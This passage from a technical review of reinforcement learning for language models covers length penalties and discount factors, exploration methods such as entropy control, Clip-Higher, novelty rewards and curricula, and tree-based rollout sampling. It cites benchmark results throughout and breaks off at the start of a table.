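$$r' = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(r - \lambda \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{n}{n^*} - 1\right), -1, 1\right), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\lambda + \eta\left(\tfrac{\bar n}{n^*} - 1\right), 0, 1\right)$$

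Here $r$ is 1 or −1, $\bar n$ is the average length in the batch, and $\eta$ is a small step size. $\lambda$ rises by $\eta$ when answers average twice the target length, and falls when they average less than the target. Wrong answers already get the minimum reward of −1, so the length penalty lowers the reward only for right answers.

These are the results of the hard cutoff and the adjustable penalty, each averaged over four mathematics tests. The two methods used different tests, so their accuracies aren't comparable with each other:

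| Method and starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune, R1-Distill 1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| ThinkPrune, DeepScaleR 1.5B | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| ThinkPrune, QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |
| LEASH, R1-Distill 1.5B, target 4,000 | 33.1% | 33.9% | 15,727 | 5,873 |
| LEASH, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, target 12,000 | 75.5% | 74.6% | 19,553 | 14,428 |
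| LEASH, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, target 8,000 | 75.5% | 70.1% | 19,553 | 12,042 |

The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no net loss of accuracy from shortening, but this understates the effect of the length limit. The model had learned from R1's answers without any reinforcement learning of its own, so the extra training could raise its accuracy while the limit lowered it. DeepScaleR, the same model after reinforcement learning, lost 2.5 points. LEASH's automatic adjustment beat a fixed penalty by 2.4 points on the small model, but the two were practically equal with the 8,000-token target.

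### The discount factor

A discount factor below 1 can also shorten answers. With a single reward of 1 at the end, a correct answer of $T$ tokens has a discounted value of about $\gamma^T$ when the model starts to write. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, that value is 0.90 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.37 for a 10,000-token answer.

Suppose a model can answer briefly, with 70% accuracy at 1,000 tokens, or at length, with 90% accuracy at 10,000 tokens. The expected discounted rewards are:

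| Discount factor | Brief answers | Long answers | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Long |
| 0.99999 | 0.70 × 0.990 = 0.69 | 0.90 × 0.905 = 0.81 | Long |
| 0.9999 | 0.70 × 0.905 = 0.63 | 0.90 × 0.368 = 0.33 | Brief |

The preference changes at a discount factor of about 0.99997. The task is the same in the last two rows, but training would push the model toward opposite habits.

Classical problems that never end need a discount to keep the return finite. A text always ends, so the usual $\gamma = 1$ causes no mathematical trouble. Yang and colleagues call lower values largely unexplored as a way to control length. (Advantage estimation has a separate decay parameter, $\lambda$, which belongs with credit assignment.)

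Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, made the main attempt to fill this gap. They start from an approximation. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its correct answers average $L$ tokens, then for $\gamma$ close to 1 its expected discounted reward is

$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\bigl[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr]$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the length term shrinks until any difference in $p$ outweighs it, so length matters only between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, once $\gamma$ exceeds some threshold below 1, the best discounted policy has the highest accuracy in the set and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal.

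The theorem doesn't specify how close to 1 the discount must be. In the example above, the threshold is 0.99997, but it would be 0.9999988 if brief answers were 89% accurate instead of 70%. The theorem also doesn't guarantee shorter answers. If every extra thousand tokens raised accuracy slightly, the most accurate policy would still produce long answers. How much a discount can shorten answers without reducing accuracy depends on how many tokens the model was wasting, which can only be measured by experiment.

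For their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO with the reward

$$R = \gamma^K r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where $K$ counts only the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by half a point to a point, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or even zeros from long numbers. A KL penalty toward a regularly updated copy of the policy kept the model from abruptly learning to stop too early. They chose the discount by lowering $\gamma$ as far as training accuracy allowed. These are some of the results:

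| Model and test | Accuracy, $\gamma = 1$ | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, $\gamma = 1$ | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

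Answers became 13% to 37% shorter in these comparisons, with little change in accuracy on the larger tests. The ten-point gain on AMC 2023 amounts to four questions out of 40, and it may be partly because the discounted runs sometimes generated more rollouts to make up for their shorter answers. A bigger limitation is that average answer lengths were all below 1,300 tokens, while the reasoning models in the length-control experiments started at 6,000 to 20,000. In a separate sweep with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, stronger discounts kept shortening answers but could reduce accuracy.

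### Discount or length penalty?

When each answer gets a single final score, a discount acts only as a length penalty, because it multiplies that score by $\gamma^K$. Under this penalty, a right answer of any length still earns more than a wrong one, and wrong answers aren't penalized for length. But subtracting 0.0001 per token from every answer's score gives a wrong answer −0.1 at 1,000 tokens and −1 at 10,000, which trains the model to stop early on hard questions. LEASH avoids this problem without a discount by clipping the reward.

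GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies a discount just as it magnifies a small format bonus. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, observe that this happens even when every answer in a group is right. If three correct answers have 1,000 tokens each and a fourth has 2,000, then at $\gamma = 0.9999$ the shorter answers each get a reward of 0.905 and the longest gets 0.819. The longest answer's advantage is then −1.73, the same as the only wrong answer in a group of four would get. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 barely helps, because the division cancels the change in scale.

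Kassenaar and colleagues remove the division. They also object that a single discount puts the same pressure on easy and hard questions, so their model begins each answer by choosing one of three modes, with these rewards for a correct answer of $n$ tokens:

| Mode | Reward | Pays best |
|---|---|---|
| NoThink | $1.3 \times 0.99984^n$ | Below about 800 tokens |
| Short | $1.2 \times 0.99994^n$ | From about 800 to 3,000 tokens |
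| Long | 1 | Above about 3,000 tokens |

On the MATH-500 test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 41% fewer tokens, 2,811 instead of 4,796, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The reduction was 76% on the easier GSM8K and 12% on AIME, so the model did use more tokens on harder problems. The discounts explain only part of these results, because the two brief modes also had hard token limits, an extra term kept any one mode from dominating, and the last third of training used no discount.

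### Why one rate does not fit every task

The value of a delayed reward depends on the rate and the length together:

| Discount factor per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | Practically 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A task ten times as long needs a discount about ten times as close to 1 for the same effect. A rate that slightly reduces the reward for a 1,000-token answer therefore reduces the reward for success on a 100,000-token task to almost nothing. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can restore the scale within a group, but it again magnifies the differences between correct answers. Without the division, groups of long answers contribute almost nothing to the update. Stronger discounts also cause numerical problems. *RECAP*, a method for vision-language models unrelated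 to the compaction method of that name, uses base rates of 0.95 to 0.99 per token. At 0.95, a reward 1,024 tokens away is multiplied by about $10^{-23}$, which is too small for a common 16-bit number format, so the software computes the returns in logarithms.

One remedy is to tie the discount rate to the expected length. *SHAPE* (2026) divides reasoning into segments and lowers the discount factor from 1 toward a set minimum as a segment grows relative to a reference length, which someone still has to choose.

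Agentic tasks bring out a real difference between a discount and a length penalty. If each turn has its own return, a discount gives early turns less credit for the final result than late ones and favors progress that comes sooner, whereas a penalty on total length treats all turns alike. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, tested this in AppWorld, where agents complete tasks across several simulated apps. After every turn their software reruns the checks that define success and rewards any increase in the share that pass. The percentages of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, were:

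| Model size | $\gamma = 0.95$ per turn | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The discounted runs varied a lot, but discounting lowered scores at every model size. Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the shortest almost always gets the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns, even on harder tasks that need them. Scores fell mainly on medium and hard tasks. The same change also improved GiGPO, an existing method whose default discount is also 0.95. At 35 billion parameters, its score rose from 57.0% to 74.4%, about level with GRPO, so the default had made GiGPO look like a worse method than it was.

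Discounting saved tokens with little harm on short mathematics problems but did harm over many turns, which goes against the idea that neglected options help most on long tasks. However, Ma and colleagues tried only one discount factor below 1, and a factor closer to 1 might do less damage. Over the 249 turns of Microsoft AI's median software task, a factor of 0.95 per turn would leave 0.000003 of the final reward.

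At the other extreme, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* uses a discount factor of zero, so each token is credited only with its own score from the teacher. This works because the teacher scores every token. With a single reward at the end, only the last token would receive a learning signal. A discount factor of zero also allows training on unfinished rollouts. Thinking Machines notes that a value above zero would be more mathematically correct but brought no improvement.

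## Exploration: sampling, entropy, novelty rewards and curricula

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so the model has to produce a right answer before training can reinforce it. Exploration is the part of an algorithm that makes an agent try things it doesn't already prefer. For language models, this usually means sampling randomly from the model's own token probabilities.

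Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only makes the starting model's likely answers more likely, an effect called sharpening, or can also find solutions that the starting model could not reach.

### Measuring what a model can reach

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, averaged over the questions of a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If the model solves question $x$ with probability $p(x)$, then

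$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - (1 - p(x))^k\right]$$

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves question A 30% of the time and question B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because 256 attempts at B almost always included a success before training and never do afterward.

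In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models scored higher at $k = 1$ in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, but the starting models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about nine points at $k = 128$. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

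Some of the base models' successes at large $k$ could be lucky guesses, since a mathematics verifier checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the grade-school questions that each model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such questions and for 23 of the trained model's 25. The pattern also held for code, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the unit tests. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results, and sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 during training helped only slightly. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's answers outperformed its base model across the whole range of $k$.

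These experiments measure what a model produces within a fixed number of attempts, so they can't show that a solution is impossible for it. They also leave open whether much longer training would change the result. A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't identify a correct answer among the 256.

### Replies from longer training

In *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 3,000 steps in five domains, and both pass@1 and pass@k kept improving.

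*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) divided the pass@1 gains of ProRL v2 and 19 other released models into three parts. Finishing means answering before the token limit, and reliability means being right once finished. Reach is the gain from problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss from the reverse cases. On physics problems, ProRL v2's whole gain came from finishing when the token limit was 8,000, as in its training. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any of the 20 models on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, five remained in that group after more sampling and a reading of the solutions. Models trained for more steps did not have noticeably greater reach.

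However, this strict definition of reach excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens. Counting those as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. The starting models had already learned long reasoning through distillation, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

The best counterexample is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3% of the 300 test problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7% after supervised training alone. It solved 33 problems that the supervised model had not, and failed one that the supervised model had solved. The gap shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so part of it might disappear with more sampling. Pretraining text probably contains far fewer formal specifications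 than worked mathematics problems, which would leave more for reinforcement learning to discover.

### Which errors training removes

Pass@k shows whether a right answer ever appears, but not what keeps the model from giving it the first time. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, divides the errors in single answers into four layers, according to what would remove them. These are the percentages for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, before and after 150 steps of GRPO:

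| Source of error | What would remove it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in sampling | A lower temperature | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| The right answer is the most common one, but not certain | A majority vote over 16 answers | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| The right answer appears, but a wrong one is more common | Someone who knows which answer is right | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| The right answer never appears in 16 attempts | A stronger teacher or an outside search | 16.4 | 16.4 |

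The total error fell by 12.6 points, and all of the net gain came from the first two layers. At the lower temperature, the untrained model scored 68.0% with a majority vote, while the trained model scored 55.7% with single answers. The majority vote used 16 times as much compute per question.

The rise in the third layer is about six questions out of 500, which is weak evidence that GRPO suppresses less common correct answers. Pass@16 also fell by three points on a harder contest set. But the experiment used a short run, a small model and few samples, so it provides little evidence about solutions that appear once in a thousand attempts.

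Fan also explains why sharpening should be expected. Suppose a model can't distinguish two kinds of question. The right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its pass@1 is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Training for pass@1 therefore eliminates B, even though a model that still wrote B occasionally could later learn when to use it. The objective itself favors sharpening.

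Sharpening doesn't seem to explain all of RL's gains, though. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sharpened a 4-billion-parameter base model directly, by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. This added about two points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on the harder AIME contest, where GRPO nearly doubled the score. The test is imperfect because the sampler worked poorly on long answers, and 22% of its AIME responses had no final answer.

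### Temperature

For each possible next token $v$, the model computes a score $z_v$, called a logit. A temperature $\tau$ controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the most likely token has a probability of 67% at $\tau = 1$, 87% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 51% at $\tau = 2$. The corresponding probabilities for the least likely token are 9%, 2% and 19%.

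A higher temperature gives more varied answers, but it adds randomness at every token, including in the middle of a multiplication. Even a small increase in the error rate matters in a long answer. If the chance of an unrecoverable error rises from 0.001% to 0.01% per token, the chance that a 10,000-token answer avoids one falls from 90% to 37%. Raising the temperature also doesn't steer the model away from approaches it has already tried, so it may repeat the same failed approach in different words.

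### Why entropy collapses

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H(s) = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. It usually falls during training, sometimes so far that the answers in a group are nearly the same and GRPO has little to compare.

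The fall follows from how policy gradients work. For a small update of size $\eta$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a), A(a)\big)$$

where the covariance is positive if likely actions tend to have high advantages. Suppose the model gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%. If A is right and training moves it to 85%, entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.42. If B is right and training moves it to 25%, entropy rises to 0.56. Fan tested five models on questions that each sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer was the most common one on only 4% to 22% of them. The first case is therefore much more frequent, and entropy falls overall.

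The classical remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds $\alpha H$ to the training objective. If $\alpha$ is too small, entropy still collapses, and if it is too large, the model starts to write nonsense. Yang and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ during training to keep entropy near a target.

Another approach changes the weight given to right and wrong answers. When researchers at the University of Hong Kong increased the weight of right answers in GRPO, entropy collapsed, according to Sina Tech's *你的模型越训越「不敢想」* (2026). Reducing that weight encouraged exploration but could make training collapse later. Their method, A-GRAE, therefore reduces the weight early in training and gradually restores it. Adding A-GRAE to DAPO raised the average of pass@1 through pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 52.2% to 53.3%, a small gain on a 30-question test.

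Restoring entropy after training doesn't fully restore the range of problems a model can solve. When Yue and colleagues raised their trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### The few tokens that matter

An entropy bonus treats all tokens alike, although most have almost no entropy. For example, few continuations make sense after "17 × 24 =". Most of the uncertainty occurs where the model chooses an approach or whether to check its work. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to use this difference between tokens. One increases the advantage at high-entropy positions, and the other restrains updates only on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance above.

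Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gain from GRPO comes from a small number of token choices. They had the untrained 4-billion-parameter model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the untrained model scored 10.0%, the mixture 18.4% and the trained model 19.3%. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%.

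The mixture also kept more variety than the trained model, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4%. Much of the accuracy gain therefore doesn't depend on losing diversity. But the mixture runs both models at every token, so it is a way to study training rather than a low-compute replacement for it.

Updating only these tokens during training may reduce accuracy. Fan reports that a method limited to such branching points scored 59.0% on MATH-500, compared with 64.1% for ordinary GRPO. One inserted token can redirect thousands of later ones, but token entropy, simple text cues and probes of the model's hidden states all predicted the decisive steps poorly.

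### Raising the upper clip limit

PPO's clipping can also suppress rare choices, because its usual limit lets one batch raise a token's probability by only about 20% of its current value. A token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, even if it began the only right answer in the group, whereas the limit doesn't restrict a token at 90%, which would reach 100% first.

DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, a change known as Clip-Higher. The rare token can now rise from 1% to 1.28% in one batch. Over 20 batches, the old limit would allow a 38-fold increase and the new one a 139-fold increase. DAPO keeps the lower limit because relaxing it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to nearly zero.

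Clip-Higher slows the loss of variety but adds no new approaches. In DAPO's experiments, which added changes one after another, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%, but Yue and colleagues found that the base model still overtook DAPO's released 32-billion-parameter model at large $k$.

### How raising and lowering entropy can both help

Some methods improve scores by reinforcing answers the model already favors instead of encouraging exploration. INTUITOR, included in the survey by Yang and colleagues, rewards only the model's certainty in its own answer, whether or not the answer is right. Other methods treat the majority answer as correct and train on that.

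Fan's measurements help explain why this can work. The small Qwen model gave the right answer 51.5% of the time at the lower temperature, but its most common answer was right for about 68% of questions. A method that makes the model always give its most common answer could therefore raise accuracy by about 16 points without being given any correct solutions. It could not raise accuracy further, and the model would do worse than before on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

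*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that the wrong favorites do less harm than one might expect because their errors mostly cancel out. In its account, each question's error pushes the shared parameters in a different direction, while the habits behind right answers push them in similar directions. Errors that many questions share, such as a common misconception, would not cancel. The measurements cover only nine training steps, during which errors were already accumulating slightly faster than chance would predict.

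Higher entropy helps later in training because it keeps less common correct answers among the samples, where a verifier can still find and reward them. A short run judged by pass@1 can therefore benefit from lower entropy, while a long run or one judged by pass@k benefits from higher entropy. In a simulation by Fan in which useful distinctions were slow to learn, adding an entropy bonus to GRPO raised pass@16 from 86.6% to 90.8% and single-answer accuracy by about one percentage point. Variety is more useful in the choice of method than in the digits of a sum.

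### Rewards for novelty

Classical agents often receive an extra reward, called intrinsic motivation, for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a maze, this is a square the agent hasn't visited. Almost every long text is literally new, so language-model methods need another measure of novelty. Yang and colleagues list six methods, based on three kinds of signal.

i-MENTOR uses prediction error, following a classical method called random network distillation. A network $f$ with fixed random weights turns each input into a vector, and a second network $g$ learns to predict that vector. The prediction is good for inputs like those seen before and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the error

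$$\lVert g(y) - f(y) \rVert^2$$

can serve as the novelty reward for a reasoning sequence $y$. i-MENTOR gives this reward only to wrong answers, which encourages new attempts after failure without making a right answer compete on strangeness.

MERCI uses a Coin Flipping Network to estimate a pseudo-count, which is roughly how often the model has written something similar. Each time a text appears, the software flips a set of coins, records +1 or −1 for each, and trains the network to predict the results from the text. After one appearance, the network can memorize the flips, so its squared predictions are close to 1. After $n$ appearances, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its $n$ flips, whose expected square is $1/n$. A squared prediction of 0.25 therefore suggests four appearances. Similar texts get similar predictions, so the network can count them together even if no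 two match exactly.

DACE combines the model's certainty about each token into one number for the answer. It penalizes high certainty on hard questions because the model is probably repeating a mistake. Certainty is rewarded on easy questions, where there is little left to explore.

All these signals can reward incoherent text instead of new ideas, especially when they work token by token. The weight of the novelty reward also needs tuning for each task. Yang and colleagues found no study that compares the methods on a shared benchmark, so it is unclear which is best or whether they are worth combining.

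Counting final answers avoids much of this difficulty, because a mathematics question usually has only a few plausible answers. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that reinforcement learning can reduce diversity even on the training questions. They add a bonus for answers that have been rare so far and a penalty for answers repeated within a batch.

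Fan derives how strong such a penalty should be. Each answer's score is its reward of 1 or 0 minus the share of the group's other answers that match it. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, five copies of one wrong answer and one different wrong answer. Each right answer scores $1 - 1/7 = 0.86$, each copy of the repeated wrong answer scores $-4/7 = -0.57$, and the other wrong answer scores 0. GRPO would give all six wrong answers the same score. The penalty also provides a training signal when every answer is wrong, provided some are repeated more than others.

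In Fan's simulation with slow-to-learn distinctions, the method raised pass@16 from 86.6% to 97.8%, but single-answer accuracy at temperature 1 fell from 76.9% to 72.3%. Restoring the ordinary objective for the last fifth of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept pass@16 at 95.8%. Fan has not yet reported results for a real language model. The method also rewards rare mistakes more than common ones, which helps only if the rare ones sometimes lead to correct answers.

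### Curricula over problems

Changing what the model practices is sometimes easier than changing how it samples, and the need for this is clearest on hard questions. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, grouped 30 AIME questions by how well a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model did on them before training. Its success rate was 22.7% on the easy group, 3.8% on the medium group and zero in 32 attempts on the hard group. Most of the improvement from training came from questions the model could already solve some of the time, and it still failed most of the hard questions in all 32 attempts after training. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

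DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which keeps only groups with both right and wrong answers and generates more until the batch is full. In DAPO's experiments, adding this after all the other changes raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%. But it fills batches with questions of medium difficulty and does little for the hardest ones. With groups of eight, a question the model solves half the time produces a usable group in 99% of cases, while one it solves 1% of the time does so in only 8%.

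Other methods change the order or weight of the questions. E2H moves from easy to hard questions according to the model's success rate, and DARS spends more rollouts on questions the model often gets wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective, in effect from $p$, the chance of success, to $\log p$. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so a question solved 1% of the time gets 50 times the weight of one solved half the time. This weighting is exact only for infinitely large groups of rollouts. Fan calculates that with groups of eight, the method still drives the probability of the rarest right answers toward zero when the model can't tell their questions from others.

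More weight doesn't help until the model produces a right answer. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard questions often stay unsolved for many steps and then suddenly become solvable. It proposes ranking the wrong answers, so that a group with no right answers still gives a training signal. Even right answers aren't always enough. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies questions that the model still solves less than 10% of the time at the end of training, even though training included right answers to them.

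### Starting near the solution

A curriculum can also change where an attempt begins. R3, a reverse curriculum, first gives the model all but the last step of a worked solution. Once the model can finish from there, R3 withholds one more step, and so on until the model starts from the original question alone.

This helps because the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps the model must complete. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. Starting from the question, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. With the first nine steps supplied, it succeeds half the time. If training then raises its success on the last step to 90%, it will succeed in 45% of attempts that start one step earlier. By the time it starts from the question, it gets each of the last nine steps right 90% of the time and only the first step is new, so it succeeds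 in about 19% of attempts. The model is therefore rewarded often throughout training, even though the verifier checks only the final answer.

R3 needs worked solutions, which are often missing for the problems that need them. MARGE instead starts from intermediate points in the model's own successful attempts, and FR3E starts new attempts where the model was most uncertain, which makes it close to branching search. The reward can also follow a curriculum. DELTA-Code first scores a program by the share of tests it passes, then rewards only programs that pass every test.

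Supplying part of a solution doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do without it. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved and supplied the physical setup in five ways. None clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. The experiment was small and did not gradually withdraw the help, as R3 does. But QuestA and KnowRL, two released recipes that supply missing knowledge during training, also extended reach by no more than 1.8 points.

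### Different strategies instead of different wording

Twenty solutions to a geometry problem can differ in every sentence and still take the same approach, such as using coordinates. Yang and colleagues see this as a weakness of most exploration methods, and several groups began to address it in 2026.

*Poly-EPO* (2026) uses a language-model judge to group answers by reasoning strategy. It then trains the policy to produce good sets of answers rather than good individual answers. A set scores well if it combines correctness with several strategies. If seven solutions use coordinates and one uses symmetry, the symmetry solution adds more to the set than another coordinate solution would. The result depends on how well the judge can distinguish a new strategy from an old one described differently.

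*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) has an agent state a strategy in words before it acts. Some later attempts account for earlier failures, and others build on a strategy that worked. Varying one sentence of strategy changes the whole attempt without adding noise to every tool call. This advantage should grow as tasks get longer.

The right kind of exploration also depends on the starting model. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) compares trying many beginnings with refining a few promising ones. Refinement helped post-trained models, whose answers vary little, but not base models, which still had many approaches to explore. Results from base models alone may therefore not hold in later stages of training.

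Noukhovitch's Never Give Up addresses the Matthew effect by targeting the hard questions. It has been tried on mathematics and code. Lambert lists it among his recent projects.

Developers report using the simpler exploration tools in released models. For ProRL v2, NVIDIA lists Clip-Higher, dynamic sampling and periodic resets of the reference model, but no novelty reward. Clip-Higher and dynamic sampling require changing only a few lines of existing GRPO-style code. A novelty reward requires training another network and tuning a weight, and nobody has yet measured its benefit under common experimental conditions.

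## Tree search and learned models of the environment

Planning means working out where actions lead before taking them. It requires a model of the environment, which gives the next state, and often the reward, for any state and action. Model-based methods use such a model to look ahead or to generate simulated rollouts. Model-free methods such as PPO and GRPO adjust the policy using rewards from rollouts in the actual environment, without predicting what the environment will do. Yang and colleagues observe that nearly all reinforcement learning on language models is model-free.

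Plain text generation doesn't require a learned model of the environment, because the transition rule is known exactly. Planning then means searching through possible continuations, as a chess program searches through moves. But an agent can't know in advance how a search engine, a website or a customer will respond, so the developer has to get those responses from the real source or train a model to predict them.

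### Growing a tree of answers

*TreePO* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that answers to the same prompt often overlap at length in how they restate the problem, name the variables and take the first steps. A tree computes a shared opening once and branches later, whereas independent sampling recomputes it for every answer.

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with six complete answers to a prompt. In each answer, it finds the two tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, ignoring those near the end. The model then writes two new continuations from just before each of these tokens. Each original answer becomes a tree of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 answers, so the prompt gets 30 in total. If the branching points are spread evenly, a continuation averages about half the length of a full answer, so generating all 30 takes about as many tokens as generating 6 + 24/2 = 18 independent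 answers.

Even with a known transition rule, the search needs a way to judge which of two unfinished answers is better. Like Math-Shepherd, TreeRL scores a step by the share of answers continuing from it that are correct, but it uses answers already in the search tree. This Monte Carlo estimate needs neither a critic nor a process reward model, and TreeRL uses differences between these scores as advantages for individual steps. The estimate is rough, since with four answers its standard error can be as large as 0.25.

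On 500 olympiad-level problems, sampling 16 independent answers produced at least one correct answer for 52.4%. Trees that branched at uncertain points reached 56.9% with 12% more tokens, and trees that branched at random points reached 54.8% with 22% more. When both methods had about four times the budget, the trees that branched at uncertain points led independent sampling by 3.6 points and used slightly fewer tokens. Choosing uncertain points therefore helps, but branching itself seems to matter at least as much.

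Hou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the trees, and it averaged 44.5% on six tests, compared with 41.6% when trained on independent answers. Two other models gained 2.1 and 1.3 points. Both methods generated the same number of tokens, but the trees required more compute overall because they supplied 30 answers per prompt for training instead of 16. When the model was trained on only 16 of the 30, it averaged 41.3%, no better than with independent sampling. The trees also took about twice as long to generate, because current inference software isn't designed for them.

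### What shared openings save

TreePO splits each path after a fixed number of tokens, for example 512, until the tree has 16 paths. If a path ends early, its share of the branching goes to the paths still running. TreePO also stops any path that starts repeating itself.

The researchers compared tree sampling with independent sampling from the same trained model. Accuracy here is for a majority vote over 16 answers, averaged over five mathematics tests:

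| Sampling method | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58.2% | 6.40 |
| Tree, 8 branches per split | 58.1% | 5.05 |
| Tree, 4 branches per split | 57.3% | 4.56 |
| Tree, 2 branches per split | 54.7% | 3.65 |

Yang and colleagues cite TreePO's saving of up to 43%, but that figure comes from the last row, where accuracy fell by 3.5 points. The tree that kept nearly all the accuracy saved about 20%.

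These figures come from sampling a finished model, not from a training run. How much a similar saving would shorten training depends on the share of each training step spent on generation. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) collect earlier measurements in which generation takes 70% to over 90% of each step when updates wait for every rollout. In their own tests with shorter answers, generation took 49% to 58%. Saving a fifth of the generation time would therefore shorten a step by about 10% to 18%.

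Using trees in training also raised GRPO's accuracy, from 46.6% to 54.6%. The ordinary GRPO run was unstable, so the gain may partly reflect a weak baseline.

Yang and colleagues describe both methods as branching at uncertain tokens, but TreePO's standard version does not. TreePO also tested giving more branches to less likely paths, which produced longer answers and the lowest accuracy of the variants compared. Giving more branches to likely paths also did worse than dividing them evenly. Uncertainty may be more useful for choosing where to branch than for choosing which paths get more branches.

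### Newer trees and graphs

The survey found only a few methods that use search inside the training loop, but this area has grown quickly. *GraphPO* (2026) compares several of them at equal token budgets. These are average percentages on five reasoning tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Qwen3-8B-Base | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
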